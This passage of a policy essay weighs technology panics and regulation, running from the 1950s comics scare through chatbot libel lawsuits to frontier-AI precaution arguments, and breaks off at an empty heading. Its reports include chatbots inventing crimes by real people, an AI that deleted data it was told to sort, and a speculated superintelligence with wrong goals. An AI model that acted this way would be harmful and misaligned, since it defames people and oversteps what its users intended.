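Splitting up Carlisle's testimony is especially misleading, because it made one boy's account look like agreement among five. The alterations make the book unusable as evidence that comics did harm. But Tilley's findings do not show that comics were harmless, and Carlisle did say that a comic had taught him about burglary. Lawmakers in 1954 could not have known about the altered notes, though they did know about the missing comparison.

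Wertham was not simply a crank. His research on segregation contributed to *Brown v. Board of Education*, according to *Seduction of the Innocent* (Allen, 2010), a Library of Congress article about his papers. Hazlitt reports that the communications scholar Bart Beaty has defended Wertham's criticism of the racism and violent misogyny in comics.

### The hearings and the Code

The Senate subcommittee held hearings in New York in April and June 1954. Most of the experts it consulted thought crime comics were unlikely to make a well-adjusted child delinquent, though some thought the comics might encourage a child who was already in trouble.

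The senators said they were not proposing censorship, but their conclusions are openly precautionary. They wrote that the country could not afford the "calculated risk" of feeding children a diet of crime and horror, and that it would be wrong to postpone "all precautionary measures" until research was complete. They wanted publishers to remove anything potentially harmful, even if nobody could prove the harm. The conclusions contain no estimate of how much delinquency this would prevent or what it would cost.

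By then the publishers' new trade association had already adopted the Comics Code, in October 1954, and chosen a former magistrate, Charles Murphy, to run it. Reviewers would inspect members' comics before printing, and approved ones would carry a seal. A 1948 code had collapsed as publishers left, although some kept printing its seal on comics that nobody had reviewed. The senators welcomed the new code and warned that if it failed, "other ways and means" would be found. Dickinson considers the new code voluntary only in name, because the publishers agreed to it under threat of regulation.

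The Code covered much more than gore. It banned vampires, werewolves and the words "horror" and "terror" in titles. Good had to triumph in every story, and no story could present divorce as desirable. Publishers also could not show police, judges or officials in a way that would "create disrespect for established authority", a rule that resembles the old law of seditious libel more than a measure to prevent burglary. The Code applied to adults' reading too, and military men were the biggest buyers of comics after children.

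Congress never restricted comics. New York's legislature passed a ban on selling certain comics to minors, but Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed it as unconstitutional. The Code worked much like prior restraint, except that a private body ran it. Because the First Amendment limits only the government, a publisher whose comic Murphy rejected had little chance of persuading a court to overrule him.

### What the Code cost

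The cost is hard to measure. The senators estimated that crime and horror comics brought in $18 million a year, assuming that shops sold half the copies. Publishers would have lost less than that if readers switched to other comics, and more if the Code also made those comics duller.

The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013) says the Code nearly destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics. Superheroes survived with changes, such as Batman gaining Batwoman as a love interest to dispel suspicion that he and Robin were a couple. The comics writer O'Neil, in *Fredric Wertham, Superhero?*, says that Wertham helped put hundreds of people out of work and that the business declined until the late 1950s. O'Neil gives no data, and television was spreading at the same time, so the Code was probably not the only cause of the decline.

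Children also lost comics they enjoyed. About 200 wrote to the subcommittee to defend them, and some pointed out that Shakespeare and Poe were full of murders too. This is a good argument that e, the share of the harm that a rule prevents, was low. Even if crime stories did encourage delinquency, removing them from comics would prevent little of it while children could find them elsewhere, as Carlisle did at the movies.

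### Was it a moral panic?

The comics scare meets Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria better than the alarm over printing or elevators does. Concern is easy to show, since many parents wrote to the subcommittee, and judges, teachers and even pharmacists campaigned against comics. There was also hostility, mostly towards publishers. The senators observed that some publishers also sold "girlie" magazines, and called the industry's defenders "hired apologists".

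Experts disagreed about the threat, but a consensus does not have to be unanimous. The National Education Association chose *Seduction of the Innocent* as its book of the year, and a sizeable part of the country clearly thought the threat was serious.

Showing that the alarm was disproportionate is harder, because nobody had measured the real effect of comics. The extreme claim that comics endangered every home was false, since over 90% of children read them and the country was not overrun with delinquents. The modest claim that some comics gave ideas to some troubled boys may well be true, but it would justify a much narrower response. Some comics carried mail-order advertisements for throwing daggers, a hunting crossbow and a .22-calibre automatic, with only a line on the coupon to keep out buyers under 17. A rule against selling weapons to children this way would have been easy to defend.

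The comic-book scare only loosely fits the volatility criterion for a moral panic, because it developed over years rather than suddenly. Critics were attacking comics in the 1940s, and Wertham campaigned against them from 1948 to 1955. Public attention then moved to television, but the Comics Code continued to shape comics for decades.

### Why the research starts again

The senators wanted long-term research that would have taken years. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes four stages that explain why such research tends to come too late. People start to worry about a new technology, often because it takes up children's time while some other problem is getting worse. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers. The scientists begin almost from nothing. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people start to worry about that instead.

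Scientists have to start over because they usually study a particular technology without a general theory of how media affect children, so what they learn about radio does little to help them understand television. They begin by asking whether the whole technology harms children. In 1941, for example, the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Only later do researchers ask which content affects which children, and whether troubled children seek it out. When the next technology appears, they return to the first, cruder question.

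Meanwhile, people come to depend on the technology. Orben draws on David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's bad effects are visible, changing it has become slow and expensive. Acemoglu and Lensman's trapped sectors have the same problem.

Orben thinks the precautionary principle is too extreme, but she does not want governments to wait for conclusive evidence either. She suggests that experts recommend measures early, on incomplete evidence, while other researchers monitor the results so that governments can correct mistakes. Her proposal conflicts with the view that past technology panics are a reason to do nothing. Her account explains why research is slow, but it does not show which fears were wrong. A shift in public concern from television to video games, for example, does not show that television was safe.

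### Video games in court

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn.* (2011) by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, recalled earlier alarms over dime novels, films and radio, and described Wertham's crusade in a footnote.

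California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between games and harm, but asked the Court to let legislators make a prediction from competing studies. Scalia refused because the law restricted speech for its content. He wrote that the state therefore bore the risk of uncertainty, and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

The proof was weak. Most of the studies found only correlations. In one experiment, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert, Craig Anderson, had testified that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of violent television, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. Even if Anderson was right, e was low, because a child who could not buy the game could still watch the cartoon, or ask an uncle to buy the game,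 which the law allowed.

But the Court did not find that violent games were harmless, and Scalia conceded that they might be a problem. California lost because it had the burden of proof. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have upheld the law, though he admitted that he could not say which studies were right. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell suggest that the majority may have demanded too much of social science.

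Justice Samuel Alito agreed only that the law was too vague. He warned against assuming that new technology is "fundamentally the same as some older thing", since some effects might become apparent only with time. He also noted that the game industry had adopted its rating system, which the majority praised, in response to a threat of federal regulation. Like comics publishers, game companies had regulated themselves under pressure, but their ratings were much milder than the Comics Code, since they gave parents information about a game's content without restricting how its story could end.

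### Teenagers and social media

People are now having the same argument about social media. In December 2025 Australia began requiring major platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, which is a precautionary regulation. The evidence on social media is far better than Wertham's evidence on comics, but researchers still disagree about what it shows.

Supporters of restrictions can point to *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025), which followed almost 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When children used social media more than they usually did, they tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later. More symptoms did not predict more use, which counts against the idea that the link exists because unhappy children go online more. The association was small, though, and something else in the children's lives could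 have caused both.

University of Manchester researchers reported a different result in January 2026. They followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found that heavier use did not predict more anxiety or depression a year later in girls or boys.

Experiments are better at establishing causes. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid people to leave one of the two platforms for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, compared with people who left for only a week. Either improvement would move an average user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Both sides can cite this result, because the effect is real but very small.

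The participants were also adults, and most of their friends stayed online. A teenager who quits alone may feel left out, while a law that removes a whole class at once could do more good, or could cut off isolated children from the people they talk to. Australia is trying such a law, and other countries can learn from the result. An age limit has real drawbacks because it requires platforms to check ages. Orben notes that British plans to do this for pornography would have created databases of very sensitive information. Small platforms may also withdraw rather than comply, as Bluesky did in Mississippi.

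The comics case cannot settle any of this. Wertham's altered notes are not evidence about the quality of the Manchester or American data. The technologies also differ. A comic book had 32 pages and was the same for every reader, while a social media feed has no last page, adapts to each user and can put a child in touch with strangers. Researchers have to check whether these differences matter.

We also do not know that the fear of comics was entirely wrong. Publishers adopted the Code before anyone had done the long-term study the senators wanted, so nobody can say how many burglaries, if any, the Code prevented.

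## Chatbots, libel and the case for relying on existing law

Dickinson concludes from the examples of comic books, elevators and the printing press that when a new technology frightens people, legislators should usually leave it to existing law. Libel by chatbot is a good test of this advice because language models sometimes produce false claims that real people committed crimes, and judges developed the rules of libel long before a machine could do that.

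### A defence of doing less

Dickinson thinks legal change should be "rare, modest, and general", and that judges should do most of it by applying old principles to new facts. People injured by a chatbot or a driverless car can already sue for defamation, negligence or a defective product. Dickinson expects statutes aimed at one technology to do worse, because legislators know too little, large companies influence what they write, and statutes are hard to revise.

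The point about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. To regulate driverless cars well, a legislature would need to know what the sensors can do and how much risk people in different places would accept for convenience. The second is scattered among millions of people, and some of it doesn't exist until somebody has to choose. Even the science may not be settled in time. Researchers have studied alcohol for at least a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for people.

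Dickinson's main example of corporate influence is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A property developer was funding a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed through their own bill to head it off, using some wording from lobbyists. Lobbying weakened the law, but Dickinson concedes that it still gave users meaningful new rights.

Agencies often leave existing rules alone because the procedures for changing them are so elaborate. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) criticizes bills in California and New York that used computing-power thresholds to decide which AI models needed the strictest oversight. Legislators meant to catch only the largest models, but many others have passed the thresholds or soon will.

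The argument about knowledge is the most fundamental of these, but it also counts against inaction. Dickinson asks whether a law on deepfake political advertisements would prevent enough deception to justify discouraging some parody, and answers that nobody knows. But then nobody knows whether voters are better off without the law either. Courts do have one advantage: they decide a single dispute after hearing evidence about what happened, so each mistake affects fewer people. They can still take decades to correct a bad rule, as they did with privity.

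Dickinson and Frazier suggest ways to make statutes less permanent, if legislators insist on passing them. A law could expire unless the legislature renewed it, take effect only once regulators had the expertise to enforce it, and require a review of its results. They doubt that American politicians will do this, because voters reward visible action. But an expiry date has worked before, when it helped to end press licensing in England.

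### Libel without a human author

A plaintiff in a libel case generally has to show that a statement was published (meaning it reached somebody other than the plaintiff), that it was false and of a kind that damages a reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. Fault usually means at least negligence, but public figures have to prove actual malice.

In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained that ChatGPT was generating false statements that he had gone to prison for bribery. He took the first steps towards suing its developer, OpenAI, but later dropped the matter. If another user reads a statement like this, publication and falsity are fairly easy to prove. Fault is harder to prove because no employee wrote the sentence, so the court has no human author to question about what they believed.

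The free-speech scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Dickinson follows, answers that courts should look at the company's conduct. Libel law has never required the defendant to have written the words. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone directory misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The telephone company could be liable even though nobody there had meant to insult the shop.

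On this view, an AI company can be at fault in two ways. The first is careless design, where an available better design would have prevented the falsehood. For example, a company might be negligent if its software never checked whether a quotation appeared in the newspaper the model attributed it to. The second is continuing to publish a falsehood after learning about it, like a shopkeeper who leaves libellous graffiti on the wall. The second kind of fault also avoids the problem of what a machine knows, because somebody at the company has read the complaint.

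Liability after notice works better for newspapers than for chatbots. A newspaper can take down an article, but a chatbot composes each answer afresh and may replace one invented crime with another when asked about the same person. A complaint about one false accusation does little to help the company predict the next. The company could block every answer about the person's criminal record, but then users could not learn from the chatbot about a real crime the person later committed.

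### The first rulings

*Walters v. OpenAI* was one of the earliest American cases. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and the summary falsely said that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, lists three separate grounds:

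- a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact;
- Walters had not shown negligence, let alone actual malice;
- he had not shown any damage.

This was an easy case for OpenAI. The journalist distrusted the summary and quickly found that it was wrong. As the ABA Journal reported, Walters had not asked for a correction, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a company ignores such a request.

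The ruling on fault is more doubtful. The judge relied on OpenAI's expert, who said the company led the industry in reducing errors. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the suit was bogus but noted that the court seemed to treat such efforts as ruling out actual malice altogether. That would be a bad rule, because a company can work hard to reduce errors overall and still ignore a letter about a particular one.

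Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its AI had falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August, before any court ruled on the claim, and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot.

His suit against Google has gone further. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) sets out his allegations. Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, and a Google employee tried to help but told him in February that she had failed and had resigned. He wrote to Google's lawyers on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He says Google's AI produced 22 more false statements between August 14 and October 17, including that he had shot a man in the leg and that women had accused him of rape. Google argues that he misused developer tools to induce the errors.

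On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, Delaware courts require only that a claim be possible, not that it be probable. Starbuck alleged that 2,843,917 people had received falsehoods about him, a figure from Google's own AI. Google objected that he was relying on a system whose unreliability was the basis of his suit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) quotes Adams's reply that the figure might be correct, although proving that anyone received the statements could be difficult. The AI may well have invented the figure too. Adams also did not know which falsehoods Starbuck's letters had identified, which could matter a great deal if the case depends on notice.

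Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case against Google. Customers read the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was untrue, according to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. It is probably not a public figure, so it may need to prove only negligence.

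Google said it had acted quickly to fix the error, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that a search still produced the error on November 11, 2025, eight months after Wolf River served its complaint. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

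Bensinger, in *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, counted at least six American suits over libel by AI in two years. By late 2025 no American court had awarded damages for libel by a chatbot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in TechYes' *Google Robby Starbuck defamation lawsuit AI chatbot*.

### Does a warning help?

AI companies warn users that answers may be wrong. These warnings were part of the reason OpenAI won in Georgia. Adams declined to consider Google's warnings until there was evidence about which users had seen them. A German court was much less willing to accept such warnings as a defense.

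Two Munich publishers sued Google after its AI Overviews linked them to scams and Google failed to answer a cease-and-desist letter. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google argued users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. In June 2026 a German court held that an Overview is Google's own statement, because it evaluates the sources and summarizes them in new words. According to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*, the judges reasoned that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check them all. Google said it would appeal.

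The Munich court has the better argument about search summaries, which exist to save people from reading the sources. Volokh adds that a statement can be defamatory even when readers know the risk of error is considerable. For example, a homeowner choosing between two solar companies might reject one after reading that it faces a fraud suit, even if she isn't sure the claim is true.

These rulings mostly support Dickinson, since none of the judges needed a statute about chatbots. But liability can be costly even for companies that have done little wrong. In a 2023 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh worried that AI companies might be unable to buy insurance against libel claims. OpenAI could pay its own lawyers and damages, but a start-up might never enter the market. General law can therefore protect large companies from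 competition, as Dickinson complains that statutes do.

Volokh also sees a chilling effect. A reporter can take extra care with a story about a private person, but an AI system may be unable to reliably tell private people from public officials. A company afraid of negligence claims might therefore make its answers vaguer about everyone, including officials whose conduct voters need to know about. Volokh considers these concerns serious but notes that courts have heard them from many other industries and usually allowed people to sue anyway.

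### The law that protected websites

Early legislation does not always restrict a technology. In 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that Prodigy counted as the publisher of the message because it set rules for its message boards and enforced them with software and moderators. Four years earlier, a federal judge had ruled in favour of a rival, CompuServe, which did not review what it carried. A service that tried to remove abusive messages could therefore face more liability than one that ignored them.

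Congress changed this in 1996, when few Americans had used the web. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online company as the publisher of other people's content. The protection does not apply if the company is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content.

Section 230 made it much safer to run a website with user comments, but much of the burden fell on people defamed in those comments. They can still sue the commenter, who may be anonymous or penniless, but usually not the website, even if it ignored their complaints. Dickinson objects that online companies now face different rules from everyone else. A newspaper can be liable for printing a libellous letter that a website could carry without liability.

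Relying on existing law can therefore hold a technology back. In 1995 existing law threatened online services with libel liability, until a statute gave them immunity. Volokh points out that Congress could give AI companies similar protection. Anyone who accepts Dickinson's argument should be as suspicious of such a statute as of one that restricts chatbots.

As it stands, Section 230 probably doesn't protect most chatbot answers, because the company's own system composes them. Two rulings about scam advertisements on Facebook, issued by one judge on the same day in March 2026, show where courts may draw the line. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, explains that the judge denied Meta the law's protection where its AI had allegedly written part of the advertisements, but granted it where its algorithm had only spread them.

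The plaintiffs who got past Section 230 still lost in June. The judge reasoned that if Meta had helped write the advertisements, the suit was about false statements that led people to buy shares, and a federal securities law barred the plaintiffs from bringing it under state law. Existing law contains many old statutes like this one that can defeat a claim for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Fake countdowns

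Dickinson's consumer-law example is deceptive interface design, often called "dark patterns". Some of these designs are only annoying, such as a button that reads "No, thanks. I don't like saving money". Others are lies, such as a countdown clock for a sale that never ends. Some websites tick a box in advance so that a customer unknowingly signs up for monthly payments.

Fraud law already covers many of these tricks, but the victim has to prove that the seller meant to deceive. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", is easier to apply because it doesn't require proof of intent. The FTC asks whether a design is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and this test works equally well for a website and a door-to-door salesman. Dickinson concludes that new laws about dark patterns are a mistake.

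This is good evidence for writing general rules, but weaker evidence for leaving matters to judges. The FTC Act is itself a statute, and Congress added the ban on deceptive practices in 1938 because the original 1914 law covered only unfair competition. The Act also depends on the kind of agency that Dickinson distrusts. If a company uses a pre-ticked box to take $10 from each of a million people, it gains $10 million, but no customer loses enough to hire a lawyer. Somebody has to act for all of them, and Dickinson acknowledges that the FTC has the resources to pursue only some offenders.

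### Where liability runs out

AI harms differ a good deal in how well they meet the three conditions for liability to work:

| Harm | Can the victim trace it? | Can the defendant pay? | Can money repair it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A false search summary costs a business its customers | Usually | Yes | Mostly |
| A driverless car injures a pedestrian | Usually | Usually | Partly |
| A deceptive website takes $10 from each of a million people | Yes, but few would sue | Usually | Yes |
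| An anonymous deepfake changes an election result | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Pupils who rely on AI never learn to write well | Rarely | Perhaps | No |
| A misused AI system causes a catastrophe | Perhaps | No | No |

Fault can be hard to prove when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, who may know which car it was but not whether the cause was careless programming, bad training data or something nobody could have foreseen. Dickinson thinks courts can handle such cases, because they could make the manufacturer pay for any injury its car causes, or presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it.

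Another option, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, is to call an AI system reasonable if it does less harm than the average for everyone doing the same task, human or machine. Suppose human drivers cause 10 injuries over some distance and AI drivers cause 4. If humans drive 90% of the miles, the average is 9.4, so an AI that causes 9 injuries passes. Once AI drives half the miles, the average is 7 and the same system fails. The standard becomes stricter as the technology spreads, without a legislature having to revise it.

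Harms that develop slowly are harder to trace, but existing law can sometimes address them. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from claims that it had designed Instagram to addict young people, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Must Face Massachusetts Youth Addiction Lawsuit* (2026) reports. A month earlier, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Meta-Section-230-Addiction-Verdict-May-2026* (2026), a Los Angeles jury had awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google for harming one young woman through negligent design. Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Such a case requires a particular person with a serious injury, who would be hard to find if a technology made a whole generation write slightly worse.

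A lawsuit cannot repair some losses, even when everything else it needs is in place. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blames a chatbot for her son's suicide. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a federal court let her claims proceed in 2025 because the company plausibly owed users a duty of care. Damages could not bring back her son, and they will deter other companies only if those companies expect a victim's family to find out what happened and sue.

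The threat also weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only $20 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $20 million to remove the risk, even though removing it would be worth up to $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the limit of the policy. Dickinson and Frazier themselves allow for narrow, temporary statutes where AI creates new risks to society as a whole, and would leave everything else to the common law.

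## Frontier AI and precaution under deep uncertainty

The legal scholars Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) want much more than a few narrow, temporary statutes. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that governments should regulate AI itself as well as its particular uses, starting while developers are still designing and training it. A developer might need a licence before building a new system or using one in a new field. The strictest rules, possibly bans, would apply to systems that improve themselves or rewrite their own code.

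Arbel and colleagues want AI rules to cover training because serious mistakes can happen there. In one case they describe, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a model's reward, so the model learned to write what human raters liked least. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think people should treat an event like this as a major accident, even though that model did no damage.

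### From uncertainty to maximin

The rule p × e × H > C is not much use if nobody can estimate p. Arbel and colleagues think this is true of AI, because it differs from earlier technologies and its progress has come in unpredictable jumps. Some opponents of regulation conclude that we should doubt harms nobody can predict, but Arbel and colleagues reply that nobody can predict the benefits either.

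That is a fair reply, but it only gets them a draw. To get from there to regulation, they need a way of choosing that does not require probabilities. They pick maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome alone. Suppose a legislature has to choose between two policies, and these numbers stand for gains and losses to society:

| | AI turns out safe | AI turns out catastrophic | Worst outcome |
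| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave AI alone | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Restrict AI | +60 | −50 | −50 |

Under maximin, the legislature would restrict AI, because the worst outcome is −50 with restrictions and −1,000 without them. Comparing expected values would lead to the same choice unless the legislature put the probability of catastrophe below about 4%.

The two rules disagree much more when the benefits are large, and neither gives a very comfortable answer. If leaving a safe AI alone would bring a gain of 10,000 rather than 100, the expected-value rule would allow up to a 91% chance of catastrophe. Maximin would still restrict AI, because it depends only on the worst outcomes.

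In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Kolt proposes a compromise that keeps cost-benefit analysis but gives extra weight to the worst cases. For example, if the legislature counted the catastrophic column of the original table twice, it would restrict AI once p passed about 2%. This is less extreme than maximin, but the legislature still needs a rough estimate of p, and somebody has to choose the weight.

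The maximin argument for restriction also depends on the restriction working. If a foreign company would build the same dangerous system anyway, the worst outcome under restriction falls from −50 to −1,000. Both policies then have equally bad worst outcomes, so maximin no longer favours restriction.

### Sunstein's objection and Gardiner's reply

Sunstein objected that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a government bans nuclear power, for instance, people may burn more coal and die of air pollution. A government that holds back AI might leave people without a tool that could have stopped a pandemic. In his view, precaution seems to give clear advice only because people look at some risks and ignore the rest.

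But Sunstein also sees a place for maximin. Arbel and colleagues quote his suggestion of an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks that nobody can assign probabilities to.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked out when such a principle would make sense, using conditions that John Rawls had set for maximin:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- people would lose little that they care about by choosing the cautious option;
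- the other options could lead to an outcome that people could not accept.

Gardiner added that the worst outcome must be realistic. Without that requirement, anyone could justify any restriction by imagining a bad enough disaster.

This is a good answer to Sunstein, because most choices fail at least one of the conditions. Banning margarine failed the second condition, because poor families lost a cheap food.

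AI probably meets the condition about probabilities, since experts' estimates are little more than informed guesses. Human extinction is also clearly unacceptable. But caution must avoid unacceptable outcomes too, and some people think it might not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a pause partly because he thinks an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first. If that would be as unacceptable as a catastrophe caused by American AI, both options could end unacceptably, and maximin gives no clear reason to choose one over the other. The condition about small losses is even harder to meet.

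### How much would people lose by waiting?

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei has a commercial reason to be optimistic because he runs a company that sells AI, but there is already some evidence of medical benefits. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system got 83% of very hard simulated cases right, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. In November, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had helped design proteins that showed signs of binding to their targets in the laboratory.

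About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in about 30 million more deaths. That is a large loss, so a long delay fails Gardiner's condition.

A year's delay might still be worthwhile. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, it would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the probability of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. But this is an expected-value argument, so it requires an estimate of how much safer the delay would make us, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

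Arbel and colleagues give four answers to people who worry that regulation would sacrifice benefits. One is that many benefits come with harms, such as economic growth that puts people out of work, and that regulation need not mean a ban. The point about bans helps their case most when the rule is mild. A few weeks of testing would delay a cure by a few weeks at most, and a rule limited to self-improving systems could exempt a diagnostic tool. But a mild rule might also prevent less harm.

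They also argue that avoiding extinction can justify giving up even enormous gains, because human life is already very valuable and people would keep inventing things without advanced AI. This goes further than Gardiner, who would use maximin only when the lost gains matter little. Their argument may be right about extinction, but it would be hard to explain to patients with incurable diseases that advanced AI might help cure.

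Their third answer is that governments could relax the rules in an emergency, such as an approaching asteroid or an exceptionally lethal pandemic. They acknowledge that there might be too little time to develop a solution. They are right that this possibility couldn't justify avoiding all regulation, but it is still a disadvantage of delay, because a government can't quickly deploy a system that nobody has built.

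Finally, they think we have a moral duty to err on the side of caution, since later generations can speed up development but cannot reverse extinction. This is the option-value argument from Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and it is probably the strongest of the four. But caution doesn't help people who die in the meantime, and the argument assumes the world can slow down.

### Wu's case against regulating speculation

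Many critics disagree over Gardiner's requirement that the worst outcome be realistic. In the Star Tribune's *How much regulation of AI is too much?* (2023), the Columbia law professor Tim Wu argues that governments should respond to actual harm rather than imagined risk. He points to thieves who used a cloned voice to steal $35 million, and to Nijeer Parks, who spent 10 days in a New Jersey jail after facial recognition software misidentified him. In his view, mass unemployment and a superintelligence that exterminates humanity remained speculation.

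Wu gives two reasons for waiting. First, regulators may target the wrong technology. In 1992, Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio tape to prevent music piracy, but the internet and MP3s soon made the format irrelevant. Second, he shares Dickinson's worry that early rules protect large companies from start-ups.

The digital audio tape example is a good warning against writing rules about one product. Wu thought policymakers might be making the same mistake with large language models, which could end up as "the Hula Hoop of the AI age". That looked possible in 2023 but is hard to believe now.

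His other example, the hundreds of billions of dollars the world spent preparing computers for the year 2000, is weaker. Few things went wrong, but this could be because programmers had fixed the faults. As with the Comics Code, seeing little harm after a precaution doesn't show how much harm the precaution prevented.

Wu's standard also works badly for the harm that most worries Arbel and colleagues. Waiting for victims makes sense with cloned voices, because a legislature can act after the first theft and prevent the next, but no legislature would be left to act after a harm that killed everyone. Wu partly accepts this. He thought the White House was right to want standardized testing and independent oversight of catastrophic risk, and he called the failure to regulate social media in the 2010s disastrous. His disagreement with Arbel and colleagues is therefore mostly about licensing.

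### Can anyone estimate the risk of extinction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there is no comparable record for extinction caused by AI, and no tested theory from which to calculate the risk. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and they argue that a government should have stronger grounds before it restricts people.

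Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that governments already regulate many risks, including climate change and pandemics, without precise probabilities. Tokson also objects to their premise that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Taken seriously, that premise would invalidate a great many existing laws.

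Tokson then argues that the estimates are better than they look, because people can break an extinction scenario into parts and find precedents for each. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system told to sort data quickly found that the fastest way was to delete it all. Other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. People can then estimate a probability for each part and multiply them to get an overall estimate.

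Splitting the risk into steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but it doesn't make the answer very reliable. Suppose one person puts the chance of building superhuman AI at 80%, of it having the wrong goals at 30%, and of it then killing everyone at 40%. The overall probability is 9.6%. Someone else could cite the same precedents, choose 50%, 10% and 10%, and get 0.5%.

Each side's argument partly helps the other. AI meets one of Gardiner's conditions for maximin if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probabilities are worthless. If the estimates are informative, as Tokson argues, lawmakers should use them rather than maximin. Tokson can still defend precaution, because a 10% chance of extinction would justify fairly expensive precautions under the ordinary rule, provided they worked.

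In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical argument, that dangerous uses of AI will spread slowly anyway. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, quotes their claim that there are already "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" on highly consequential tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor mention medical regulation in the United States and the European Union's AI Act. The AI Futures Project counters that a very influential website had released an untested update just two days before the group began writing its reply.

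Rules on medical devices will slow AI in hospitals, but they do not cover a company's decision to let a model write the code for its next model, though that decision is also highly consequential.

### What the agents did next

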